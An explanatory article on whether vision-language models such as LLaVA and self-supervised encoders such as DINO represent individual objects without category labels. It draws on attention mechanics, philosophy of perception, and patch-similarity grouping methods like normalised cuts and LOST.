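# How multimodal AI models represent objects, and whether they do so without category labels

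## From image patches to named objects: the background

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes in an image and text and produces text in reply. A user can give it a photograph of a dog beside a car, ask what is next to the car, and get the answer "a dog". Many VLMs consist of three networks in a row. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors (each a list of numbers), a much smaller network called the projector converts those vectors into a format the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer.

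A correct answer doesn't show what the vectors inside the model represent. They might represent this particular dog as one thing separate from the car, or fur in the lower left of the picture, or just the presence of a dog, with nothing linking its head to its tail. The particular dog is an instance and the kind "dog" is a category. A model could represent categories well and instances poorly, and ordinary questions might not reveal this. Some encoders learn from labelled or captioned images and others from images alone, so researchers can also ask how far a network comes to represent objects that nobody named for it.

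### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is a convenient example because its design is simple and public. Its later version, LLaVA-1.5, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The encoder cuts each image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The grid is the same whatever the picture shows. If the dog fills a quarter of the frame, it covers an area equal to about 144 patches, and many patches along its outline contain parts of both the dog and the car.

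This way of feeding an image to a network comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, whose vision transformer (ViT) is the basis of every encoder below. Its input is

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x_1E;\ x_2E;\ \dots;\ x_NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Here $x_i$ is patch $i$ written as a row of numbers (588 for a 14-by-14 patch in three colours). $E$ is a learned matrix that maps the row to a vector of fixed length (1,024 numbers in LLaVA's encoder). The class token, $x_{\text{class}}$, is an extra learned vector that corresponds to no patch and collects information from the whole image. $E_{\text{pos}}$ adds a learned vector for each position in the sequence.

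The position term lets the network tell identical patches apart. Suppose the dog stood between two cars of the same make and colour. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that only position can then separate a patch on one car from the identical patch on the other. Without it, the two patches would have the same vector at every layer, and no later step could recover which car each one came from. The original ViT's position vectors contain no two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. A newer encoder, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), instead gives each patch a pair of coordinates and makes the interaction between two patches depend on their relative position.

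The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in the "Large" ViT. Each layer does two things:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is attention, in which patches exchange information. MLP is a small network that works on each vector separately, and LN rescales the numbers. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. A patch on the dog's ear therefore has a vector after every layer, all of the same length, and a researcher can examine any of them. The first mostly describes the patch itself, while a late one may also contain a good deal of information about the rest of the dog, or about the car or the scene.

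Attention is the only route by which anything gets from one patch to another. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Attention Is All You Need*, it reads

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices turn each patch's vector into a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. To update the ear patch, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every patch in the image, including its own, which gives one score per patch. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, so that they don't grow with the size of the vectors. The softmax function then converts them into positive weights that add up to 1, and the ear patch receives the weighted average of all the values. For example, suppose an image had only three patches,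 an ear, a tail and a car door, and their scaled scores for the ear's query were 2, 2 and 0. The weights would be about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the ear's update would draw equally on the ear and the tail and very little on the door.

Attention can therefore link the patches of one object. Every pair of patches gets a score at every layer, however far apart they are, so a dog's ear and tail can exchange information even when a lamp post hides the middle of the dog. The score depends on both patches, and training can shape the matrices so that pairs from the same object score high. Each layer runs several such operations in parallel, called heads (16 in the Large ViT), each with its own matrices. But the formula does not require grouping by object. Weights that link patches by colour, texture or nearness fit it equally well, so experiments are needed to show whether training produces links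 by object.

The encoder's output passes to a projector. In LLaVA-1.5, the projector has two layers and converts each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096, the length of its language model's word vectors. The resulting vectors, one for each patch, are called visual tokens. They go into the language model in a single sequence with the vectors for the words of the question.

The language model is also a transformer, but its attention uses a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. If the question follows the image, its words can draw on all 576 visual tokens, but the visual tokens get nothing from the question. A token from the top row of the image also can't draw on the rows below at this stage, although the encoder has already mixed information in both directions. At the last position, a final matrix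 and another softmax convert the vector into a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. This is the first step at which "dog" has to appear as a word. The model then emits a word or part of one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

### Four ways to train an encoder, and where names enter

The same ViT can come out of quite different training. Four objectives recur in the research on objects.

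Class labels are the oldest of these training signals. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attached a classifier to the final class token and trained the whole network to pick the right entry from a fixed list. They used ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and two larger collections of 14 million and 303 million images with roughly 20,000 classes each. Class names enter only at the top of the network, as positions in the list, so the network never receives the words "golden retriever". Each ImageNet photograph also has just one label, normally for its dominant object. For the dog beside the car, the label would cover only one of the two, and training would treat the other as background. Researchers discard the classifier afterwards, but the network learned the features below it by sorting images into those classes.

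CLIP replaces the list with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, times a learned scale. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

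CLIP's training loss falls when each image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption lies closer to its own image than to the other images. Each batch held $N$ = 32,768 pairs. The captions supply names for the whole image. The model represents the picture as one vector and the text as another, and nothing marks which patches the word "dog" refers to. Names also shaped the choice of data. Radford and colleagues collected pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, including every common word in the English Wikipedia and the entries of WordNet, a database of English word meanings.

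DINO, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, uses no text. Its method is self-distillation, in which a network learns to match a slowly changing copy of itself. The procedure takes two large crops and several small ones from the same photograph. The copy, called the teacher, processes only the large crops, and the student processes all of them. Each network ends in a long list of scores, which a softmax turns into a distribution, and the student's weights change so as to reduce

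$$-\sum_k P_{\text{teacher}}(k)\,\log P_{\text{student}}(k)$$

for pairs of different crops. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Two adjustments to the teacher's scores, centring and sharpening, prevent the useless solution in which every image gets the same output.

This loss does not use names. The entries $k$ have no assigned meaning, and training determines what they track. Li and colleagues suggest that the objective should favour features of objects, since different crops of a photograph tend to show the same object. This reasoning works best for pictures of one main thing. With the dog and the car, one small crop may contain only fur and another only a wheel. Both have to match the same teacher output, so the network has no obvious reason to represent the dog and the car differently.

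Its successor adds a loss at the level of patches. In Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), *DINOv2*, the training hides some patches from the student, and the student has to match the teacher's output for exactly those patches. Siméoni and colleagues add a further term for DINOv3, Gram anchoring, to keep the similarities between patches from growing noisy over a long training run:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2$$

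The rows of $X_S$ are the student's patch vectors, scaled to length 1, and those of $X_G$ come from an earlier stage of the same training. Each product is a table of the similarity between every pair of patches. The term lets individual vectors change as long as the student's table stays close to the earlier one. A row of the table, laid out as an image, is an affinity map, which shows how similar one patch is to all the others. DINOv3's training acted on these maps directly, which matters when studying them.

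Masked reconstruction needs neither text nor a teacher. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) train a masked autoencoder (MAE) by removing 75% of an image's patches at random, running the encoder on the rest, and having a second, smaller network fill in the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. They remove so many patches because a network can restore a single missing patch by extending the lines and textures around it, whereas reconstructing a mostly empty image should require some understanding of the whole. This training uses no category names, but the encoder is often fine-tuned on class labels afterward, and an "MAE" fine-tuned this way is no longer label-free.

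DINO and MAE are label-free in training, meaning that they learned without class names or captions. However, their training images came from ImageNet, which people had assembled category by category. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues built a set of 142 million images without using text or metadata, but they did so by retrieving web images that resembled those in curated collections, including a large version of ImageNet. DINOv3 draws mostly on public Instagram posts, but batches of plain ImageNet still make up 10% of its training. None of these networks received labels, but a human list of categories influenced which images they were trained on, and probably made well-framed single objects more common than they are in the world.

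### Captions after the encoder

Joining an encoder to a language model brings names in even if the encoder never had any. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on 595,000 images with captions. The loss was the usual one for language models,

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image})$$

where $y_t$ is the next token of the caption. The projector thus improves whenever its output makes the frozen language model more likely to produce "dog" for a picture whose caption contains "dog". In the second stage they kept the encoder frozen and trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 samples of questions, descriptions and answers. GPT-4 had written these samples without access to the images. It worked from captions and from lists of boxes, each with coordinates and a name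 such as "backpack" or "suitcase", so this stage supplies names of objects together with their places.

In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) did much the same with DINOv2 as the encoder. They froze the encoder and the language model, then trained a projector on detailed captions that averaged 167 words. Only the encoder of the resulting VLM was trained without labels. If a researcher finds the word "dog" in one of the VLM's visual tokens, the projector may have put it there, and the language model had already learned the word from text.

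The design does allow one useful inference. A projector like LLaVA's works on each patch's vector separately and cannot move information from one patch to another. It can attach a name to a patch, but if the visual tokens for ear and tail already share something as they enter the language model that marks them as parts of one dog, the encoder must have supplied it. (Some VLMs use projectors with attention of their own, and for those the inference fails.)

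### The binding problem and object files

People asked how separate features combine into one object long before these networks existed. If a system registers colours in one place and shapes in another, a display with a red square and a green circle produces four entries: red, green, square and circle. A green square beside a red circle produces the same four. To tell the displays apart, the system must also represent which colour goes with which shape, a requirement known as the binding problem.

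The psychologist Anne Treisman made the problem of joining features into objects central to research on visual attention. She argued that people register simple features across the whole visual field at once, but must attend to a location to join the features there. Li and colleagues recount that Christoph von der Malsburg brought the term "binding" into neuroscience in 1981, by analogy with variable binding in computer science. He proposed that neurons signal that they belong together by firing in time with one another. Li and colleagues cite two signs that the brain has to work to bind features. People have trouble with conjunction search, where the target differs from its surroundings only in a combination of features, such as a red square among green squares and red circles. Patients with Balint's syndrome, a disorder that follows brain damage, still perceive features but fail to assign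 them to the right objects.

A ViT's patch vectors already provide part of the solution, since the vector for a patch in the middle of the red square contains both its colour and its position. Shape is harder because no single patch contains the whole square. The network has to relate the patches along the outline to each other, and then relate the resulting shape to the red inside it. For encoders, object binding means representing which features or patches belong to the same object.

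CLIP's training objective may not require the model to learn which features belong to which object. The model has to pick the caption "a brown dog beside a red car" over 32,767 others in its batch, and few of those, if any, will describe a red dog beside a brown car. An unordered list of the features in the picture would nearly always be enough to choose correctly.

Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that the visual system keeps object files, which are temporary records of individual things. The system keeps track of each thing by its location and movement. Its colour, shape and eventually its name go into the file, and these can change while the file remains the same. For example, onlookers may take a speck in the sky for a bird and then for a plane, while following the same speck. In this theory, as in the related theory of visual indexes, the visual system picks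 out an individual thing before assigning it a category. Some model designs, such as slot attention, add a fixed set of containers for objects. A standard ViT has no such component, only a class token and one vector per patch, so anything that works like an object file would have to form within those.

### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Most of the evidence on whether models form object representations comes from a few techniques. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors of a frozen model, for example to predict from two patch vectors whether both patches lie on the same dog. If the probe succeeds on new images, the information is in the vectors, though the model may not use it. Ablation means deleting or overwriting part of a model's internal state, such as one attention head or one direction in the vectors, and measuring what gets worse. In activation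 patching, which is more selective, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an internal vector from one run into the other at the same layer, and check whether the output changes to match, for example from "dog" to "cat".

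## Stating what would count as an object-directed representation

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in a model's patch vectors that is strong whenever a photograph contains a dog and weak otherwise. The pattern could represent "dog-stuff here", "some dog" or "this thing", meaning the particular animal in the photograph. A photograph with one dog can't separate these readings, because all three are true of it. A photograph of two similar dogs helps separate them. It contains more dog-stuff, and "some dog" is still true, but a model that represents particular things now needs two states, one for each dog.

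An object-directed representation is an internal state that stands for a particular thing, as opposed to a texture, a place or a category. Deciding whether a state qualifies requires knowing when a network's state is about anything at all, and what it takes for it to be about a particular thing.

### Being about something, and being about a thing

Philosophers call aboutness intentionality, a term that has no special connection with intending to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the Latin *intendere*, to be directed towards a goal or thing, and credits Franz Brentano with reviving it in the late nineteenth century. Its article *Intentionality* quotes, in translation, Brentano's 1874 claim that every mental phenomenon has "a direction upon an object (by which we are not to understand a reality)". Scholars still dispute whether he meant objects that exist only in the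 mind, according to PhilPapers' *Brentano*. For neural networks, the useful part is the qualification that the object need not be real. Someone can be afraid of a burglar who isn't there, so being about a thing can't simply mean being caused by it.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) makes the same distinction between information and representation. Information is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, and it is always true, whereas a representation may be false because it is meant to stand for something. Suppose the dog pattern also appears for a fox in poor light. The pattern is not mistaken as information, since it indicates both dogs and badly lit foxes. It is wrong about the fox only if something makes it stand for dogs alone. According to Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, theories that build content out of causal regularities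 alone have had great difficulty explaining how such errors are possible.

However, a representation can be about something without being about a particular thing. P. F. Strawson called sentences such as "there is snow there" feature-placing. The philosopher Xiaoqiang Han explains that they describe a feature of the world at some place and time, typically a general kind of stuff. They don't pick out any particular thing. "There is dog here" would work the same way, and would be equally true of one dog or five.

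A vision transformer is well suited to feature-placing, which is the main alternative to an object-directed reading of its patch vectors. Each vector combines a position with information about what is there, so a grid of 576 patches could amount to 576 statements such as "fur here" and "metal there". A language model could use such a list to answer many questions about a picture of a dog without having any state that stands for the dog.

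In *Word and Object* (1960), Willard Van Orman Quine described what feature-placing lacks. "Water" and "apple" both apply to parts of the world, but "apple" also divides its reference. Someone who has mastered the word knows how much counts as one apple and where another begins. A learner could say "yes" every time someone points at an apple without having mastered this. The learner also has to handle "the same apple" and "another apple". In Quine's well-known example, a linguist hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean rabbit, undetached rabbit parts, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and every sighting fits all of these. Likewise, if a classifier detects the dog pattern in new photographs with perfect accuracy, this shows only that the pattern occurs when dogs are present.

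### Picking out a thing without describing it

Quine held that the ability to distinguish "the same" object from "another" comes with language. If that were true of all reference to objects, a vision encoder that never processed a word could hardly refer to them. Two later bodies of work give reasons to think the ability does not require language.

Pylyshyn (2001), in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, argues that a visual system needs a way to pick out a thing without describing it, much as the word "that" does. Suppose a viewer has registered several things in a scene and then notices a scratch on one of them. To record the scratch, the visual system has to find its existing record of that thing. A stored description such as "the red one" might identify it, but not if several things are red or the thing has since changed colour. A similar need arises with relations,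 because a viewer can't judge that six dots lie in a line without somehow selecting those six, whatever they look like.

Pylyshyn proposes a visual index, a pointer that connects a thing in view to later processing without encoding any of its properties. Early vision groups features into clusters, and recently active clusters compete for a pool of four or five indexes. Assignment is mostly automatic. For example, a thing that suddenly appears will attract an index. The index then stays attached while the thing moves and changes, within limits that experiments have to establish. Only indexed things are available for further steps such as recognition or pointing. The object files introduced above each need a link to their object, and on Pylyshyn's account the index provides it without using the file's contents.

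The best-known evidence comes from multiple object tracking. Observers look at eight to 24 identical shapes, a few of which flash briefly to mark them as targets. All the shapes then move unpredictably for about ten seconds, and the observer has to say whether a given shape was a target. People can follow up to five targets among ten identical shapes, and in the original study they answered correctly more than 85% of the time. Since the shapes looked the same, location was the only description unique to each one at any moment. Pylyshyn and a colleague simulated an observer who visits the targets one at a time, stores each location and later returns to the shape nearest to it. The simulated observer did much worse than people. Pylyshyn concedes that the results don't rule out every alternative, such as encoding all the target locations in parallel.

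When Pylyshyn says that an index doesn't encode properties, he means that the system doesn't use a record of a thing's properties to follow it. He accepts that the thing gets and keeps its index because of properties it has. The same distinction applies to networks. If a model marks two dogs as different because they stand in different places, the mark could still work as a pointer, as long as later layers use it to refer to a dog and not to describe its place. Researchers have looked for such marks in VLMs and call them binding IDs. A binding ID, or binding index, is a vector component that shows which object a feature belongs to and carries no information about what the object is.

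Tyler Burge reaches a related conclusion from the science of vision in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). According to Schwarz's *Review of Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that an organism can represent an object without language and without knowing the conditions for being that object, but it needs a suitable causal relation to the object. According to the review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge finds two elements in every perceptual state. One singles out a particular, the other attributes a kind, property or relation to it, and either can go wrong.

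Burge distinguishes perception from mere sensing by constancy, the capacity to represent a thing or attribute as the same even when the stimulation from it varies greatly. For example, a plate seen from an angle looks round even though its image on the retina is an ellipse. Countless arrangements of objects could have produced the same retinal pattern, and the perceptual system has to select one. Burge thinks that without this capacity, describing a response as accurate or inaccurate doesn't help explain it. An amoeba's response to light can be described this way, but the description adds nothing to the chemistry. He holds that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception, but only conjectures that they are necessary.

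Constancy for an attribute is weaker than constancy for a particular object. An encoder might give nearly the same vector to a spaniel seen from the front and from the side because it has learned to ignore viewpoint. If it also gives that vector to every other spaniel, it has achieved constancy only for a kind of dog, and the vector lacks the information needed to tell one spaniel from another.

### When a state of a network represents anything

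In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate vector. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that many explanations of model behaviour need a stronger notion. Her example is a language model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might say that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, but this explains the error only if some state of the model represents parts of speech. She proposes three criteria for saying that a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property. She offers these as building blocks for theories of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

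Each criterion comes with a test, which transfers to images without much change. Let $Z$ be the property "these two patches belong to the same object" and $h$ the pair of patch vectors. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the vectors and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but the expected loss of a probe can never fall below it. If half the pairs in a test are same-object pairs, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.4 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.6. The quantity belongs to a whole set of inputs. Harding points out that a single vector, taken by itself, carries no information about anything.

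To test use, the researcher edits the vectors and checks whether the output gets worse. The edit $a$ has to satisfy two conditions:

$$H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

Here $g_Z$ is any successful probe for $Z$ that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the vectors, and $g_Y$ is any such probe for another property $Y$. The edit must make the $Z$ probes less certain and leave the predictions of the $Y$ probes almost unchanged. The second condition is hard to meet for objects, because patches on one dog tend to share colour and texture and to lie close together. An edit that removes "same object" may also damage information about colour, texture and position, so a worse answer would be weak evidence that the model had used "same object". Harding also considers it an open problem to determine which probes resemble the later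 layers.

Researchers can test for misrepresentation by correcting a model's internal state. Suppose a model assigns a bushy tail to the wrong one of two dogs and answers a question about it incorrectly. If an edit to that state moves the probe readings towards the true assignment, changes nothing else, and thereby improves the answer, the state had misrepresented the scene. A model with no information about which dog has the tail does not misrepresent the scene, because its state contains no assignment to correct.

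Other papers use different criteria. *Use and usability* (2026) places usable information between information that merely exists and information that a system uses. To be usable, information must reach other parts of the system in a format they can decode. Object information that an encoder contains but a projector loses would not be usable, however well a probe could read it, because it would not reach those parts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like Harding's on information and use but rejects the one on misrepresentation. It argues that accuracy and inaccuracy alone don't explain why a system succeeds or fails, so the capacity for error should not be a criterion for diagnosing representation.

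Burge would object that Harding ties error to performance. In an interview, he says that perception's job is "to get something right, not to get something done" (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014, in *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*). An animal that too often mistakes harmless things for predators misrepresents its surroundings, but may be fitter as a result. Similarly, a VLM that confuses two brown dogs will still answer "brown" when asked the colour of either. An output score therefore reveals errors about objects only if the question has a different answer for each candidate object.

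### Does being about objects require a body?

Harding's criteria presuppose that vectors can be about things in the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what could make this true of a system that only processes numbers. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding". Three of them connect a representation to other words, to a store of facts, or to perceptual and motor representations in the same system. A fourth concerns how speakers come to understand each other. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, and they argue that this is the one that matters.

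Coelho Mollo and Millière judge whether a model's states represent things in the world by their causal history, meaning how the states came to have their role. Giving a model images does not settle the question. CLIP's training on captions, for example, only links a representation of a picture to a representation of a text within one system. They argue that some language models trained only on text have the right kind of history, particularly after further training on people's ratings of their outputs, while some models trained on images may not. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that it is unclear what this achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. The account can still be used for object representations, since a state could stand for a particular dog in a system that understands nothing.

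A more demanding tradition holds that only a creature that acts can be directed at objects. Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026) give a recent version in *The Sensation Modulating Network*. They object that image generators and learned world models are built from what someone else's camera recorded, whereas an animal builds its world from the effects of its own movements. Their central condition is "haltability", the ability to hold opposed forces in the body actively in balance. They argue that nothing can be an object for a creature that can't stop and attend, because it can't keep something available, leave it and come back to it. They add that an object must have more than one property, so felt resistance alone is not enough.

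Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to views of this kind that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. Linking a concept to motor and sensory states connects it to more internal states, and someone still has to explain how those are about the world. The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. Nagarjuna and Karnam ask what directed experience requires, and say they aim to show that their architecture is possible, not that it is correct. They also leave simulating the binding of properties across senses for later work, although their account of objects depends on this binding.

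Burge partly supports both sides. He treats the processes that produce perception as automatic, not as something the individual does. But he also holds that perception is of rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts because animals have eaten, fled from and steered around whole bodies. A frozen encoder has no such history, so whatever makes its representations about whole dogs rather than dog parts has to come from its training, and it is an open question whether training on still photographs is enough. Two of the embodied theorists' demands still apply to a system without a body. It must be able to return to the same thing, and it must join several properties in one object.

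### Five testable criteria

The following list draws on the work discussed above, though no author discussed there proposes it. It lets us judge experiments on quite different models by the same standard.

1. *Unity*: the model links the parts and properties of one thing. The vectors for a dog's ear and tail have to share something that the vectors for the ear and the car door lack. Two patches of the same fur will be similar anyway, so the telling cases are parts that look different, such as a black nose and a white tail, and lookalike patches on separate things. A probe that predicts whether two patches belong to one object tests this.

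2. *Individuation*: the model keeps two things of the same kind apart. This is Quine's requirement. The danger is that a model separates two identical cars only as "car on the left" and "car on the right", which is feature-placing again. Scenes with touching or overlapping things of one kind make a harder test than well-spaced ones.

3. *Persistence*: the model re-identifies the same thing after it has moved, turned or passed behind something. Pylyshyn shows why still displays can't test this fully. In older studies people seemed to find an object's shape by way of its location, but the objects never moved, so the results fit selection by object equally well. Video and changes of viewpoint can pull the two apart. They need a lookalike in the scene, or a model could pass by recognising the kind.

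4. *Use*: later computation depends on the state. Ablation and activation patching test this, subject to Harding's condition that the edit leaves other properties alone.

5. *Possible error*: the state can be wrong about which thing it stands for, and the mistake has identifiable consequences. A model might carry one dog's state over to another when their paths cross, and then describe the wrong animal.

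The possibility of error is the most contested of these. Pylyshyn would deny that an index can be in error, because it doesn't represent its object *as* anything and so can't misdescribe it. But he also allows that people sometimes lose an index while tracking, and that a stored model of the display may help them recover. An index that has moved to the wrong disc still fails at the task of following the original one, and the criterion requires only this kind of error. Without some such standard, a state's switch from one dog to another couldn't count as an error.

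A system can also meet some of these criteria without meeting others. A detector of fur texture can meet the use criterion without standing for any particular thing. It may respond to a woolly rug by mistake, but that error is about texture rather than which thing it stands for, so the detector fails the possible error criterion. An encoder's vectors might meet the unity and individuation criteria even though the language model does not use that information. A model that meets every criterion except persistence represents the things in a picture as separate for as long as it processes that picture, which is a substantial result but well short of an object file.

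### Four senses of "label-free"

None of the five criteria involves names. Whether a model meets them without labels is a separate question, and "label-free" can mean at least four things here.

A model is label-free in training if it learned without class names or captions. Self-supervised training is not always label-free in this sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière use "self-supervised" for training without manually labelled data, and their examples include models trained on images paired with captions, which contain names.

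A model's representation of an object is label-free in processing if it appears at an earlier layer than the first one where the object's name can be read. Whether a representation meets this test depends on the reading method, since a better method may detect the name at an earlier layer.

A representation is label-free in use if the model can act on an object it has no name for, for instance by pointing out which of several unfamiliar shapes moved. People do this when they track identical discs.

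A test is label-free in measurement if it doesn't rely on category names. A probe can fail this condition even when the encoder was trained without labels. If annotators outlined "dogs" and "cars" in the probe's training data and left everything else as background, the probe may have learned which kinds of thing count as objects.

A model can be label-free in one sense but not the other. DINO's encoder is label-free in training, but it only turns images into vectors. It needs another network to point at an object or answer questions about it, whether or not the object has a name, so the encoder alone isn't label-free in use. LLaVA with its CLIP encoder could be the reverse. It learned from names throughout training, but it might still link the patches of an unfamiliar gadget and answer questions about it.

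A model trained without labels can still form categories. An encoder trained on images alone can place all spaniels close together because they look alike, and it would then have a category that nobody named. Training without labels therefore doesn't show that a model represents a particular spaniel rather than spaniels in general.

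## Measuring whether patches group into objects

The unity criterion requires the vectors for one object to have something in common. The simplest possibility is that they point in roughly the same direction, while vectors from different objects point in different directions. Researchers can test this by comparing the vectors with one another, without training a probe or using category names. They need human outlines of the objects only to score the result.

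### From patch vectors to a score

The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors of two patches after the same layer. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The table of these values for every pair is called the Gram matrix, and each of its rows gives the affinity map of one patch.

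Suppose an image had only six patches. Three lie on a brown dog with a white tail, and three on a car with a brown bumper. The similarities (invented for this example) are:

| | ear | flank | tail | bumper | door | window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ear | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| flank | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| tail | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| bumper | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
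| door | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| window | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

The ear's row contains one mistake, since the brown bumper is more similar to the ear than the white tail is. We can score the row by setting a threshold and checking which patches exceed it. The true positive rate is the share of the dog's other patches above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of the car's patches above it. At 0.75 only the flank passes, so the rates are 1/2 and 0. At 0.35 the bumper also passes, and the false positive rate rises to 1/3. At 0.2 the tail passes too, and the true positive rate reaches 1. The door and the window pass only at lower thresholds.

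Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives an ROC curve, and the score is the area under it (AUC). For the ear, the AUC is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83. Pairing each of the dog's other patches with each car patch gives six pairs, and the AUC is the fraction in which the dog patch is more similar to the ear. The only exception is the tail and bumper pair, where the bumper is more similar. Random similarities would score 0.5 on average. The other five rows of the table each score 1, so the average over all six patches is 0.97.

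A single row leaves out most of the table. Researchers can use the whole table by treating the patches as points in a graph, with each similarity as the strength of a link. If they delete every link weaker than 0.5, the six patches form two groups, the dog and the car. The ear and the tail end up together despite their similarity of 0.3, because both link to the flank. But the result depends on the threshold. At 0.35, the link between the ear and the bumper remains and joins all six patches into one group.

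The normalised cut avoids a fixed threshold. It looks for the split into groups $A$ and $B$ that minimises

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

where $\text{cut}(A,B)$ is the total strength of the links between the groups and $\text{vol}(A)$ adds up the links of each patch in $A$ to all the others. Separating the dog from the car severs links worth 1.3, and so does splitting off the tail alone. The denominators decide between them. The dog and car split scores 0.50, the lowest of any, and the tail alone scores 1.14, because a single patch has a small volume.

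### DINO's attention maps and object discovery

Interest in this kind of grouping grew out of Caron and colleagues' finding that attention maps from the last layer of a DINO encoder outlined objects, although DINO was trained without outlines or labels. Comparing the class token's query with each patch's key gives a score for every patch, and these scores form an attention map when laid out on the grid. Different heads picked out different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

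"Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers" compared DINO's attention maps with human outlines of objects. For each image, the patches that held 60% of the attention formed a mask, which was scored by its Jaccard similarity to the outline (the area the two share, divided by the area that either covers). With a small ViT and 16-pixel patches, DINO's masks scored 45.9 out of 100. The same network trained on class labels scored 27.3, only slightly above the 22.0 for one with random weights.

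Other self-supervised encoders show the effect too. *Teaching Matters* (2022) applied the 60% rule at every layer of several encoders and found that MAE and two other self-supervised methods could match DINO's maps. Encoders trained on class labels or captions had much worse maps in their late layers, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. Averaging the patches' attention maps, instead of using the class token's, greatly improved the result for CLIP's final layer, so patches can contain an outline even when the class token's map is poor.

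This kind of attention map depends on what the class token draws on to describe the whole image. It may separate foreground from background without separating foreground objects from each other. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) adds that DINO trains the class token to match whole images, not to locate objects, which makes its attention maps too noisy to use directly for finding them.

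LOST, which *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels* (2021) introduced, compares the patches with one another instead. It assumes that patches within an object correlate more with each other than with the background, and that an object covers less of the image than the background does. It then works as follows:

1. Link every two patches whose similarity is positive. LOST uses the patches' keys, which show the differences between them particularly well.
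2. Count each patch's links and choose the patch with the fewest as the seed. Since the background is large and resembles itself, a patch with few links is probably on an object.
3. Add further patches that have few links and correlate positively with the seed.
4. Keep every patch that correlates positively, on average, with this set, and draw a box around the result.

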